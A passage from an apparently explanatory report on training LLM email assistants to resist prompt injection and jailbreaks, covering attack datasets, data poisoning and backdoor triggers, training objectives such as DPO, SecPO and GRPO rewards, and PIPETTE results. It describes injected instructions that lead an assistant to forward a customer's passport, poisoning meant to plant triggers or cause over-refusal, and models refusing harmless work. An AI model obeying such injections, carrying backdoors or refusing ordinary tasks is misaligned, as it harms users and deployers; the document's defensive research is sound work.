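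WildJailbreak is still in use, for example in *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026). But it covers jailbreaks, and chat logs are a poor source of prompt injections. Games and contests have supplied other kinds of attack. *Tensor Trust* (2023) published more than 126,000 attacks written by players of an online game, many of them simple in structure. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from a Microsoft contest that is much closer to the travel company's problem, since contestants attacked an email assistant.

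Newer training sets rely less on a fixed collection of attacks. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) presents an OpenAI dataset for teaching models which instructions take priority when those from the system prompt, the developer, the user and a tool conflict. During training, the system generates new attacks as the model changes, so the model can't simply memorise an old list. A program checks the answers, rather than another model.

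*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) also uses code to write the responses. It starts with two conflicting instructions for processing a piece of text, such as one to put it in capitals and one to put it in lower case, and runs a small program for each. One result follows the instruction with priority and the other follows the wrong one. This makes correct examples easy to produce reliably, but a conflict over capital letters is very different from an attack involving a stolen passport. Real records are still valuable because they contain the situations that attackers actually exploit.

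### Ordinary examples in the mix

If every example with an outside email contains an attack, the model can do well in training by treating all outside emails as suspect. The training set therefore needs plenty of examples of ordinary work, including some with harmless material that looks like an attack.

WildJailbreak has four kinds of prompt: plain harmful requests, harmful requests written as jailbreaks, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports an experiment that left out the harmless kinds. The researchers trained versions of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model and tested them on 250 harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. The version trained on all four kinds refused 4 of them (1.6%), while the version trained only on the harmful kinds refused 136 (54.4%). The harmful-only version resisted real jailbreaks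 slightly better, with an attack success rate of 0.2% compared with 1.7%, but few deployers would accept so many more refusals of harmless prompts in exchange.

Both versions also trained on 300,000 general examples with no safety purpose. These were not enough to prevent the refusals, so the model also has to train on harmless text that closely resembles the attacks.

For the email assistant, some of that text is easy to find in any mailbox. A hotel writes, "Please ignore my last email, the dates are 12 to 14 May." This resembles an attack, but the assistant should use the new dates. Another hotel asks for a copy of the guest's passport before arrival. The assistant should mention the request in its summary and leave the decision to the booking agent. If the agent then tells it to send the copy, the assistant should do so.

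Sometimes the user wants the model to follow instructions in a document. An agent might ask the assistant to fill in a visa form according to the notes in an attachment, and a model that ignores all such notes can't do this. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* reports that Wallace and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in 2024 by training models to follow lower-priority instructions that fit the main task and ignore those that conflict with it. The assistant should follow a note about which box takes the passport number, but not one that tells it to email the passport elsewhere.

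Pairs of nearly identical examples are especially useful. In one, the booking agent asks the assistant to forward the scan to the hotel, and in the other, the same sentence appears inside the supplier's email. The words, the tool and the passport are the same, so the model can tell the two apart only by who gave the instruction. The developer should also include emails from the original hotel that contain no attack. Adding prompts with several harmless requests in a row would counter the distrust of later questions that Li and colleagues found.

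There are no fixed proportions for the training set. In the main WildTeaming experiment, 100,000 of the 500,000 training examples were harmful prompts, and another 100,000 were harmless prompts that resembled them. A model used mostly to process documents may need a different balance from one used mostly for chat.

### When someone submits false reports

Outsiders can also influence a model when their reports are added to its training set, and not all the bad data they supply is malicious. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real case in which a user responded favourably to a chatbot's jailbroken answers. A developer that treated praise as a sign of a good answer would train its model to comply with jailbreaks.

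An attacker could try to implant a behaviour, such as trusting any email that contains a certain phrase, or to provoke over-refusal. For instance, the attacker could send many reports of attacks that all mention the same hotel chain, until the assistant refuses to handle that chain's emails.

Limited access can be enough to damage a model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers. Training on those votes taught a model with about 7 billion weights false facts and insecure coding habits, without noticeably affecting its general abilities. But malicious data made up 10% of the 2,000 training examples, a far larger share than one user would normally contribute at a big developer.

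Keeping the share of malicious text small may not protect a model much, though. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text.

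The researchers found the same pattern when they gave finished models further training, a setup closer to adversarial retraining. The models learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

These experiments don't show that 250 false attack reports would corrupt a commercial model. The researchers could write both the input and the response in each poisoned example. Someone who submits an attack report controls only the input, because the developer supplies the response. The backdoors were also simple, and the researchers did not test whether those planted at the start would survive later safety training. Further training on clean data weakened one of them. Souly and colleagues note that researchers know less about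 how practical it is to get poisoned examples into later training.

However, 250 examples is not a reassuring number when one report can be expanded into 700. Expansion helps someone who tampers with a report for the same reason it helps the developer. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that tampered jailbreak reports could make a filter retrained on them block harmless requests or miss harmful ones, even when the tampered material made up only 1% of the training set. The experiment retrained a filter, not an underlying model, but any developer who expands reports automatically has reason to worry.

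### Checks before training

The obvious first check is to try to reproduce each reported attack. An attack that never happened will usually fail every time. But a malicious report can contain an attack that works, as those in the filter experiment did, so reproducing the attack doesn't prove that the report is safe to use.

To make it harder for one person to dominate the training set, the developer can cap the number of examples from any one report, account or company, and give more weight to weaknesses that several unrelated deployers have reported. Anonymous accounts are easy to create, so a cap per account does little unless the developer also checks who is behind them. A cap that is too strict would hurt the travel company, which has only one record and nobody to confirm it.

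Changing the names and settings also helps. If every variant is set in a different made-up hotel, reports aimed at one chain lose most of their effect. The safest approach is probably for someone at the developer to describe the trick in their own words and build the examples from that description, so none of the submitted text goes straight into training. This takes longer and can lose a detail that made the attack work.

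When Huang and colleagues had a language model screen attack reports for tampering before expansion, it missed about 10% of the tampered ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Such reports are hard to screen because even a clean one contains hostile text.

People therefore need to review the original reports and a sample of the generated examples, looking for a brand, phrase or topic that appears suspiciously often and for unjustified refusals among the corrected responses. Nobody can read every variant, and reviewers may not recognise a trigger that looks like ordinary text. Testing the retrained model on normal work and breaking down the results by topic and sender can reveal over-refusal that an average would hide. This testing is much less likely to reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

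## How the model is trained to resist the attacks

The developer now has several hundred versions of the supplier's email, each with an example of what the assistant should have done, and a large stock of ordinary email. Training changes the model's weights in many small steps. Each step is meant to lower a number called the loss, which is higher the worse the model handles an example. What the model learns therefore depends on how the developer defines the loss.

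### Doing well under the worst attack

Most adversarial retraining tries to approximate an objective from the image research of 2017. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write it like this:

min_θ E_(x,y)∈D [ max_δ∈T(x) L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

The developer looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss when each training example contains the most damaging attack from a permitted set.

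| Symbol | Meaning | For the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's weights | What the developer adjusts |
| D | The training set | All the example emails and correct responses |
| x | An input with no attack in it | The system prompt, the booking agent's request and the hotel's genuine email |
| y | The right output | The summary and the draft reply |
| δ | The attacker's change to the input | The hidden passage |
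| T(x) | The changes the attacker may make | Any text a sender can put in an email, but no change to the system prompt or the agent's request |
| f_θ(x + δ) | What the model does with the attacked input | Whatever the assistant does after reading the email |
| L | The loss | How far the assistant's behaviour is from y |
| E | The average over the training set | The average over all the examples |

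For images, the plus sign means ordinary addition, because an attack adds a small amount to each pixel's brightness. For an email, it means inserting the hidden passage into the text.

The attacker searches for the worst δ while the weights stay fixed (the "max"), and the developer searches for better weights (the "min"). The developer also decides what T(x) contains. If it contains only emails, the objective does not reward the model for resisting instructions in a calendar entry.

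The attacker's search is quick for images but slower for text. A pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, so the attacker can use the network to calculate which way to nudge each pixel to raise the loss. Text can't be changed that gradually, so the search has to swap whole tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, and try the result. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible passages of just 20 tokens.

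Faster search methods help, but they are still too slow to attack every training example as the model changes. A well-known method called GCG took more than 30 minutes per example, according to *Aligning LLMs to Be Robust Against Prompt Injection* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024). By 2026 the fastest methods of that type needed about a minute on one graphics processor (GPU), according to *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). At that speed, attacking each of the 19,157 examples in the *SecPO* training set once would keep one GPU busy for 13 days, and by then the model's weights would have changed and the attacks would be out of date.

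The search is also incomplete. The worst attack it finds may be much milder than the worst possible one, so the developer is minimising an underestimate of the worst-case loss. A low loss at the end of training can mean that the model is resistant or that the search was weak, and the developer can't tell which from the loss alone. Searching for longer doesn't necessarily help, because an automated attacker that finds one working trick tends to keep rewording it. He et al. found this in two leading attack methods, and the method with more successes usually produced the less resistant model.

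### Copying what the model does without the attack

The simplest practical method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy a recorded example. Google DeepMind got its recordings for Gemini by adding a warning to the attacked input. He and colleagues describe another way, which is to take the attack out. The developer runs the original model on the hotel's genuine email and keeps the run if the assistant finishes the job. It then puts the hidden passage back into the email and trains the model to take the same actions anyway. The loss for one example is:

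loss = −Σ_t log p_new(a_t | c′_t)

Here a_t is the action the model took at step t of the clean run, such as opening the email or writing the summary. c′_t is everything the model has read and done up to that step, with the attack in place. p_new is the probability the model in training gives that action. If the hidden passage cuts the probability of the right next action to 20%, that step adds 1.61 to the loss. Raising the probability to 90% reduces this to 0.11. The developer also applies the same loss to emails without attacks, so the model keeps doing its ordinary work.

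The method takes little compute and is stable, but the model learns only from the recorded run. If the retrained assistant does something slightly different at the first step, such as searching for an earlier booking, the recording doesn't show what to do next. He and colleagues suspect that this is one reason the method can make models worse at ordinary tasks.

Another problem is that raising the probability of the right answer does little to lower the probability of the wrong one. In an image classifier with ten labels, the probabilities add up to 1, so any gain for the right label comes from the other nine. A language model chooses among more than 10,000 tokens at every position, and an answer may run to hundreds of tokens. The probability gained by the right answer can come from any of a vast number of other answers, so the probability of the one that forwards the passport may hardly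 change.

### Preferring the right answer to the hijacked one

SecAlign, the method in *Aligning LLMs to Be Robust Against Prompt Injection*, therefore trains on both the right answer and the hijacked one. Chen and colleagues start with a set of ordinary instructions, each with data to work on and a good answer. For each instruction, they pick a second one at random and add it to the end of the first one's data, as an attacker would. They use the first instruction's answer as the right one and the second's as the hijacked one, so nobody has to label the examples.

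They then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers:

loss = −log σ( β · log[ p_new(R | x′) / p_old(R | x′) ] − β · log[ p_new(H | x′) / p_old(H | x′) ] )

R is the right answer, H is the hijacked answer and x′ is the attacked input. p_old is the probability given by the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, usually 0.1, sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference model.

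At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the right answer by 5 and lowers that of the hijacked answer by 25. The value inside σ is then 0.1 × 30 = 3, and the loss falls to 0.05. Most of that improvement comes from lowering the probability of the hijacked answer, which supervised fine-tuning barely does. When Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Llama model both ways, the average log-probability of the hijacked answers fell to about −140 with supervised fine-tuning and about −300 with SecAlign. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so the difference between the two figures matters more than either figure.

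Keeping a second copy of the model nearly doubles the memory that training needs. To compensate, the researchers used a standard technique that adds a small set of new weights and trains only those, which make up less than 0.5% of the total.

Meta SecAlign, a later version, changes two details of the training data. The model as it was before this training writes both answers, and the planted instruction goes at the beginning or the end of the data with equal probability. Varying the position should weaken the distrust of late text that Li and colleagues found. Meta SecAlign also puts outside text in a separate type of message, so the model doesn't have to work out which text came from the user. This helps only if the deployer's software labels the text correctly.

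#### A reference model that obeys attackers

DPO keeps the new model close to a reference model, which is meant to stop training from damaging the model's other abilities. Here the reference model is the one that forwarded the passport scan. Chen and colleagues point out that DPO therefore holds the new model close to the old one's behaviour on attacked inputs, which is the behaviour the developer wants to change.

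Their alternative, SecPO, shows the reference model the clean email instead. In the formula, p_old(R | x′) becomes p_old(R | x), and p_old(H | x′) becomes p_old(H | x), where x is the input without the attack. This keeps the new model close to the reference model's behavior when nobody is attacking it. The substitution is possible only in training, where the developer planted the attack and can remove it.

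For any one example, SecPO and DPO push the weights in the same direction but with different force. Suppose the hidden passage had shifted the original model's log odds by 50 toward the hijacked answer and away from the right one. When the value inside σ reaches 3 under DPO, the example's force has dropped to 0.05, and the model has nearly stopped learning from it. For the same model under SecPO, the value is 3 − (0.1 × 50) = −2, and the force is 0.88, about 19 times as much. An attack that hardly affected the original model gets about the same force under both methods. SecPO therefore puts more of its training force on the attacks that worked best.

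### Rewarding a finished job

Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation both need answers prepared in advance. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts instead. He and colleagues give each attempt this reward:

reward = U(1 − A)

U is 1 if the assistant completes the user's task, and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task. Each is otherwise 0. The reward is 1 only when the assistant completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. On emails without an attack, the reward is U.

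A reward of 1 means little by itself, because some emails are easy and nearly every attempt succeeds. A widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model try the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the assistant handles the supplier's email four times:

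| What the assistant does | U | A | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the summary and draft, leaves the scan alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Writes the summary and draft, and forwards the scan | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Refuses to handle the email | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Forwards the scan and does nothing else | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Refusing gets the same penalty as giving a stranger a customer's passport. The travel company would consider a refusal much less serious, since it delays the booking agent by a few minutes.

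If the developer rewarded security alone, with 1 − A, the four rewards would be 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the refusal would earn as much as the finished job. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a comparison model with this type of reward and used a separate term for ordinary inputs to keep it useful.

Partial credit for refusing is another option, but it can teach the assistant to give up on hard emails. If a refusal earns 0.3, its advantage in the table becomes −0.06, which is close to neutral. On a hard email where no attempt finishes the job safely, however, the rewards might be 0, 0, 0.3 and 0. The refusal's advantage is then +1.73, the same as that of a perfect attempt in the table.

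Under GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward. If the assistant forwards the scan all four times, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The developer therefore needs to start with a model that occasionally resists the attack, which is one reason to do some supervised fine-tuning first.

### Feedback on each token

The second attempt in the table contains a good summary and draft reply, but its single score of −0.58 discourages both along with the theft. Token-level feedback is meant to correct this by scoring each token separately.

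In SecOPD, the model in training answers the attacked email. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the clean email and scores that same answer, token by token:

feedback on token t = log p_old(token t | clean email, answer so far) − log p_new(token t | attacked email, answer so far)

The feedback is positive when the token would have been more likely without the attack. The following probabilities are invented, but they show how this separates the parts of an answer:

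| Token | Original model, clean email | Model in training, attacked email | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A room date in the summary | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.18 |
| The start of a command to forward the scan | 0.001 | 0.4 | −5.99 |
| The start of a refusal | 0.01 | 0.3 | −3.40 |

Training has little effect on the summary but strongly discourages the forwarding command. It also discourages the refusal, because a model that saw only the genuine email would have had no reason to refuse. The method doesn't need a separate judge or a definition of success for each task.

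The original model's scoring probably works best at the point where an answer goes wrong. The model scores each token based on the answer so far, so once the answer includes half of the attacker's address, the model gives the other half a high probability even though it was never exposed to the attack.

He and colleagues instead leave the attack in the email when they score each token. They score it twice, once after a note to ignore the planted instruction and once after a matching note to obey it. The feedback is the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. Because the notes have the same format, most effects of the format cancel out. A token gets a bonus if it is more likely after the "ignore" note and a penalty if it is more likely after the "obey" note.

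They add this feedback, within a fixed limit, to the whole attempt's advantage. The forwarding command would then score below −0.58. A refusal follows neither note, so its tokens would probably stay near −0.58, and training would then favor refusing over stealing. The researchers also reward the model for checking, before it acts, whether the text contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. In their test on a small Qwen model, the other rewards reduced benign utility, and the token-level feedback restored it.

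### Attacking the numbers instead of the words

All these methods need attacks to train on, and searching for them is slow. A faster substitute is to change the embeddings instead of the words. An embedding is the list of numbers a model converts each token into before processing it. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, as pixels can, so the fast search methods from image research work on them.

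Xhonneux and colleagues use this in training against jailbreaks. They start with a harmful request, then shift the embedding of every token slightly in whichever direction makes the harmful answer more likely:

δ_next = δ + α · sign( gradient of log p_new(harmful answer | x + δ) )

The gradient gives the direction for each number, and α is the size of the step. They repeat the step ten times and cap the total shift at 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding, depending on the model. Then they adjust the weights so that, despite the shift, a refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.

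The researchers compared the computation their method needed with that of R2D2, an earlier method that trains against GCG's text attacks. One R2D2 attack took 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model, while one embedding attack took 20. Updating the weights on one batch took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with embedding attacks, although R2D2's batches were four times as large. The researchers calculated that R2D2 needed at least 299 times as much computation over the whole of training.

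A real attacker can't send a shifted embedding in an email, because it doesn't correspond to any text. The method therefore works only if a model that withstands these artificial attacks also withstands written ones. This was largely true for jailbreaks on models with 2 to 7 billion weights, and the same fine-tuning without the embedding attacks did not make them more resistant.

The right answer in those experiments was always the same one-line refusal, whereas the right answer to a prompt injection depends on the task the model was given. Chen and colleagues tried embedding attacks when developing SecPO, a defense against prompt injection, but did not find them effective and went back to searching over text. The saving is therefore much better established for jailbreaks than for the travel company's problem.

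### One patch or many rounds

In the simplest schedule, the developer attacks the old model, collects the attacks that succeed and retrains once. This is the schedule that He and colleagues use, and they acknowledge that a single pass can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the retrained model. For example, if the assistant learns to ignore instructions hidden by formatting, the attacker's best remaining option may be a fake system notice, which attackers rarely tried before because hidden text worked so well.

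In repeated rounds, the developer trains a new attacker against each new version of the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, did this for jailbreaks. In each round:

1. The attacker, itself a language model, writes eight variants of each of 1,024 prompts.
2. The researchers score each variant by how far it tips the current model towards the harmful answer, with an adjustment for how far it tips the original model.
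3. The attacker trains on the best and worst variants of each prompt, so that it writes more like the best.
4. The model trains on the best variant, with a safe answer as the right one and a harmful answer as the wrong one.

After this training, plain harmful requests succeeded 11% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, compared with 31% after training against a fixed attacker. But the model also refused more harmless prompts, 41% compared with 32%.

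SecPO goes further in its main experiment and attacks the model's current weights before every update. The search uses an attacker model and a judge model, as automated adaptive tests do, and tries eight versions of the planted text in each round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the target model is trained on the most effective version. The whole training set requires about 4.6 million attempts. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs for a model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

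Chen and colleagues saved the successful attacks and used them to train a model with 27 billion weights, without searching for new ones. The training took 7 hours on 8 GPUs, about a fifth of the GPU time used for the earlier model, even though the new model was more than three times as large. It also became much more resistant. A developer with several models could run the search once and use the saved attacks to train all of them, but the attacks would no longer be tailored to each model's weaknesses.

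Later rounds can also stall, because an attacker trained by reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. If every attempt fails, all its advantages are zero. He et al. expect that an attacker starting from the original model might stall in this way against their retrained one. A stalled attacker doesn't prove that the model is secure, since a person or a different search method might still find an attack that works.

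### How later training can undo the resistance

The model's resistance to the supplier's email depends on the same weights as everything else it can do. When the developer trains the model on new examples, each step adjusts those weights to lower the loss on those examples, even if this worsens behaviour they don't cover. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a model loses earlier skills this way.

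Repeated rounds of training can by themselves make the model lose resistance it learned earlier. Once the model resists hidden formatting, the attacker stops using it. Hidden formatting then disappears from the training data, so nothing reinforces that resistance while the weights change to handle fake system notices. The original email might work again five rounds later.

Training unrelated to security can have the same effect. Suppose customers complain that the assistant is bad at filling in visa forms, and the developer trains it on thousands of examples in which it follows the notes in an attachment. This rewards the model for following instructions in outside text, which is close to the habit that the earlier training suppressed. Souly and colleagues saw a related effect when further training on clean data weakened a backdoor they had planted. Ordinary training can probably weaken resistance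 to attack in the same way, without anyone intending it.

The usual remedy is to keep some old attacks in every later training set. The 700 examples from the travel company's record would make up about 3% of a later set of 20,000. In preference optimisation, the developer can also use the last hardened model as the reference, so that training keeps the new version close to a model that already resists the email rather than to the earlier one that did not.

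Neither remedy is guaranteed to work, so the developer should also replay the old attacks before every release, including those unrelated to security. The travel company can also replay the attacks in its own record whenever it switches to a new version.

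## Whether training on known attacks protects against new ones

Replaying the supplier's email against a new version of the assistant shows whether it still falls for that email. The next attacker will write a different one, and nobody can test a model on attacks that don't exist yet. To estimate how well training protects against new attacks, researchers train a model on one collection of attacks, then attack it with methods that weren't used to create the collection.

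Tests on "unseen" attacks may use a known trick in new wording or an entirely new trick. Resisting a reworded trick is much easier, so a low attack success rate means little unless the reader knows how much the test attacks differed from those used in training.

### A larger collection and a weaker model

In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether training on more recorded attacks makes a model more resistant. They used two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections that work. They ran both against two small undefended models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn, a set of simulated jobs for AI agents. Each pair combines something the user wants done with something the attacker wants done. The researchers saved every successful injection in a separate collection for each attacker.

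| Model attacked | Attacker | Task pairs broken at least once | Attacks collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 |

They then retrained each model on each collection, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. They tested the retrained models on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo, another set of simulated jobs, covering office work, Slack, travel and banking. The test used three attacks that had supplied no training data: a static set called ChatInject and two adaptive searches, TAP and Genetic, which could try about 250 injections on each task. The next table gives the worst of the three attack success rates, by task.

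| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |

PISmith supplied the larger collection for both models, but training on it produced the weaker model in three of four settings. The exception was supervised training on Qwen3-4B, where the larger collection did better by one task.

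Only the first row has a sizeable gap. If the two sets of 40 results were independent samples, two equally good collections would produce a gap at least as large as 19 against 11 about 6% of the time (chi-square about 3.4, p about 0.06). But both models faced the same 40 tasks, so the samples aren't independent, and the correct p-value depends on how many tasks both models failed. It would be about 0.008 if all 11 failures were among the 19, and about 0.2 if none were. The number of shared failures can't be worked out from the published totals.

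The other three rows differ by only one or two tasks, which isn't evidence of anything by itself. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that a larger collection is automatically better, but much weaker evidence that it is worse.

The training method made a bigger difference than the collection. On PISmith's attacks, Qwen3-4B failed 19 tasks after reinforcement learning and 5 after supervised fine-tuning, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance.

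The rates apply only to a deliberately hard set of tasks. Running both searches on all 420 of the study's AgentDojo task pairs could have taken 209,160 runs for each defence, so the researchers picked 40 on which static attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B. The test tasks also weren't entirely new to the retrained models, because AgentDyn extends AgentDojo. The two share tools for email, calendars, banking and files, and have some similar attacker goals.

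### Many wordings of a few strategies

He and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to the attackers' tendency to reuse one working trick across tasks. A successful injection earns the same reward whether the trick is old or new.

Both attackers include a bonus for variety, but it depends on differences in the text. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its attacker got the bonus by changing capitalization, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text. PISmith's bonus for less predictable wording shrinks once its attacks succeed often enough, which is when encouraging new attacks would help most.

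The travel company's model developer could make the same mistake by hand. Its 14,400 possible variants of the supplier's email use only 15 disguises, so they contain at most 15 ways of getting the model to obey, however much the task, the tool or the private data varies. A second attack record from an unrelated company could easily add more new ways than another thousand variants of the supplier's email.

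To test their explanation, He and colleagues had to count strategies instead of texts. A small language model reads each successful injection and writes a short explanation of how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An embedding model turns every explanation into a list of numbers, so that similar explanations get similar lists. The researchers then look for 32 basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce all the explanations:

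minimise ½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α · (sum of the absolute values in Γ)

X holds the explanations, D holds the basic strategies, and Γ records how much of each strategy goes into each explanation. The first term is the error in reproducing the explanations. The second penalizes using many strategies at once, with strength α, so each explanation ends up as a mix of only a few. The small language model also names the strategies, and the procedure merges near-duplicates to produce a dictionary of strategies.

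For a new injection, the procedure selects the dictionary entries that best match it. A larger language model then rates how completely those entries explain how the injection works, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers rescale this rating to run from 0 to 1 and call it the explainability score. The score is near 1 for a reworded old trick and near 0 for a trick missing from the dictionary.

They built a new dictionary after every 25 training steps from everything each attacker had collected so far, then scored the unseen ChatInject attacks against it. If an attacker had kept finding new strategies, the scores should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's stayed flat or drifted down after the first 50 steps.

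The downward drift reveals a weakness in the measure. The collection only grows, so it can't lose a strategy, but the score is based on a summary of it, a dictionary limited to 32 entries, in which thousands of copies of a common trick can crowd out a rare one. The score also relies on a language model's ratings, which the researchers have not checked against human judgement. They don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the gap between the two collections.

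Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* advises buyers to ask how many distinct techniques a vendor's testing covered. The travel company could ask its model developer the same question, but the answer would depend on how the developer decides whether two techniques are distinct.

### Rewarding the attacker for new strategies

PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues built, gives its automated attacker a second reward:

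coverage reward = (1 if the attack succeeded, otherwise 0) × (1 − explainability score)

A successful injection earns 0.05 if it scores 0.95 against the current dictionary and 0.90 if it scores 0.10. A failed injection earns nothing, so the attacker doesn't benefit from writing original nonsense. This reward has half the weight of the ordinary reward for success.

The dictionary has to change during training, or the attacker could find one trick missing from it and keep repeating it. PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps, adding only injections that scored below 0.5. It keeps the older entries so the attacker can't gain by returning to a trick it had dropped.

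With this reward, the scores on the unseen ChatInject attacks reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. The models trained on the new collection also did better than those trained on either of the older ones, in all four settings:

| Model and training method | Better of the two older collections | PIPETTE's collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |
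| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 12.5% (5 of 40) | 2.5% (1 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 10.0% (4 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 5.0% (2 of 40) |

Each gap is small, between three and six tasks, but their agreement makes the improvement more believable than any one row does.

It's less clear that variety caused the improvement. PIPETTE's collection is also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama, so quantity could explain the result too. PIPETTE also worked on 12 task pairs at each step, with fewer attempts on each, while RL-Hammer and PISmith worked on 4. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE made 3,000 visits to task pairs and the others made 1,000 each. Some of the improvement could come from this wider exposure rather than from the coverage reward. He et al. acknowledge that the collections differ in size and sampling. A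 cleaner experiment would draw equal numbers of attacks from the same tasks and vary only the number of strategies they contain.

### Resistance and lost work

A model can also avoid being hijacked by doing less. He and colleagues ran the retrained models on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with no attack present and measured benign utility:

| Model and training method | Before | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
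|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 61.86% | 54.64% | 60.82% | 59.79% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 61.86% | 49.48% | 53.61% | 58.76% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE's own training | 61.86% | – | – | 64.95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 40.21% | 29.90% | 25.77% | 35.05% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 40.21% | 15.46% | 16.49% | 29.90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE's own training | 40.21% | – | – | 41.24% |

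Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the number of tasks Llama completed from 39 to 15. No travel company would accept that loss in exchange for security. The drop also casts doubt on the security itself, because an assistant that rarely gets as far as opening an attachment has few chances to forward one.

This may explain part of the advantage of supervised training, which gave both a lower attack success rate and lower benign utility than reinforcement learning with all three collections and both models. It can't explain the whole advantage, because Qwen3-4B lost only three of its 60 completed tasks after supervised training on PIPETTE's collection, and attackers hijacked it on one task out of 40.

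PIPETTE's own training method, with its reasoning checks and token-level feedback, avoided the loss of utility on both models. Qwen3-4B gained three tasks and Llama gained one, too few to count as improvements.

In experiments on Qwen3-4B, the researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. With only the reward for finishing safely, ChatInject's success rate fell from 46.19% to 3.57%, and the model finished 45.48% of the attacked tasks. Adding the reasoning checks raised that share to 56.90%, and adding token-level feedback raised it to 58.10%. Most of the protection came from the basic reward, and the additions mainly helped the model finish the user's work.

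### The full method against persistent attackers

He and colleagues gave the complete method a harder test on three models, including two larger ones, Qwen3.6-27B and OpenAI's openly released GPT-OSS-20B. The same 40 tasks and two adaptive searches gave these attack success rates:

| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
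| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Developer's own training only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

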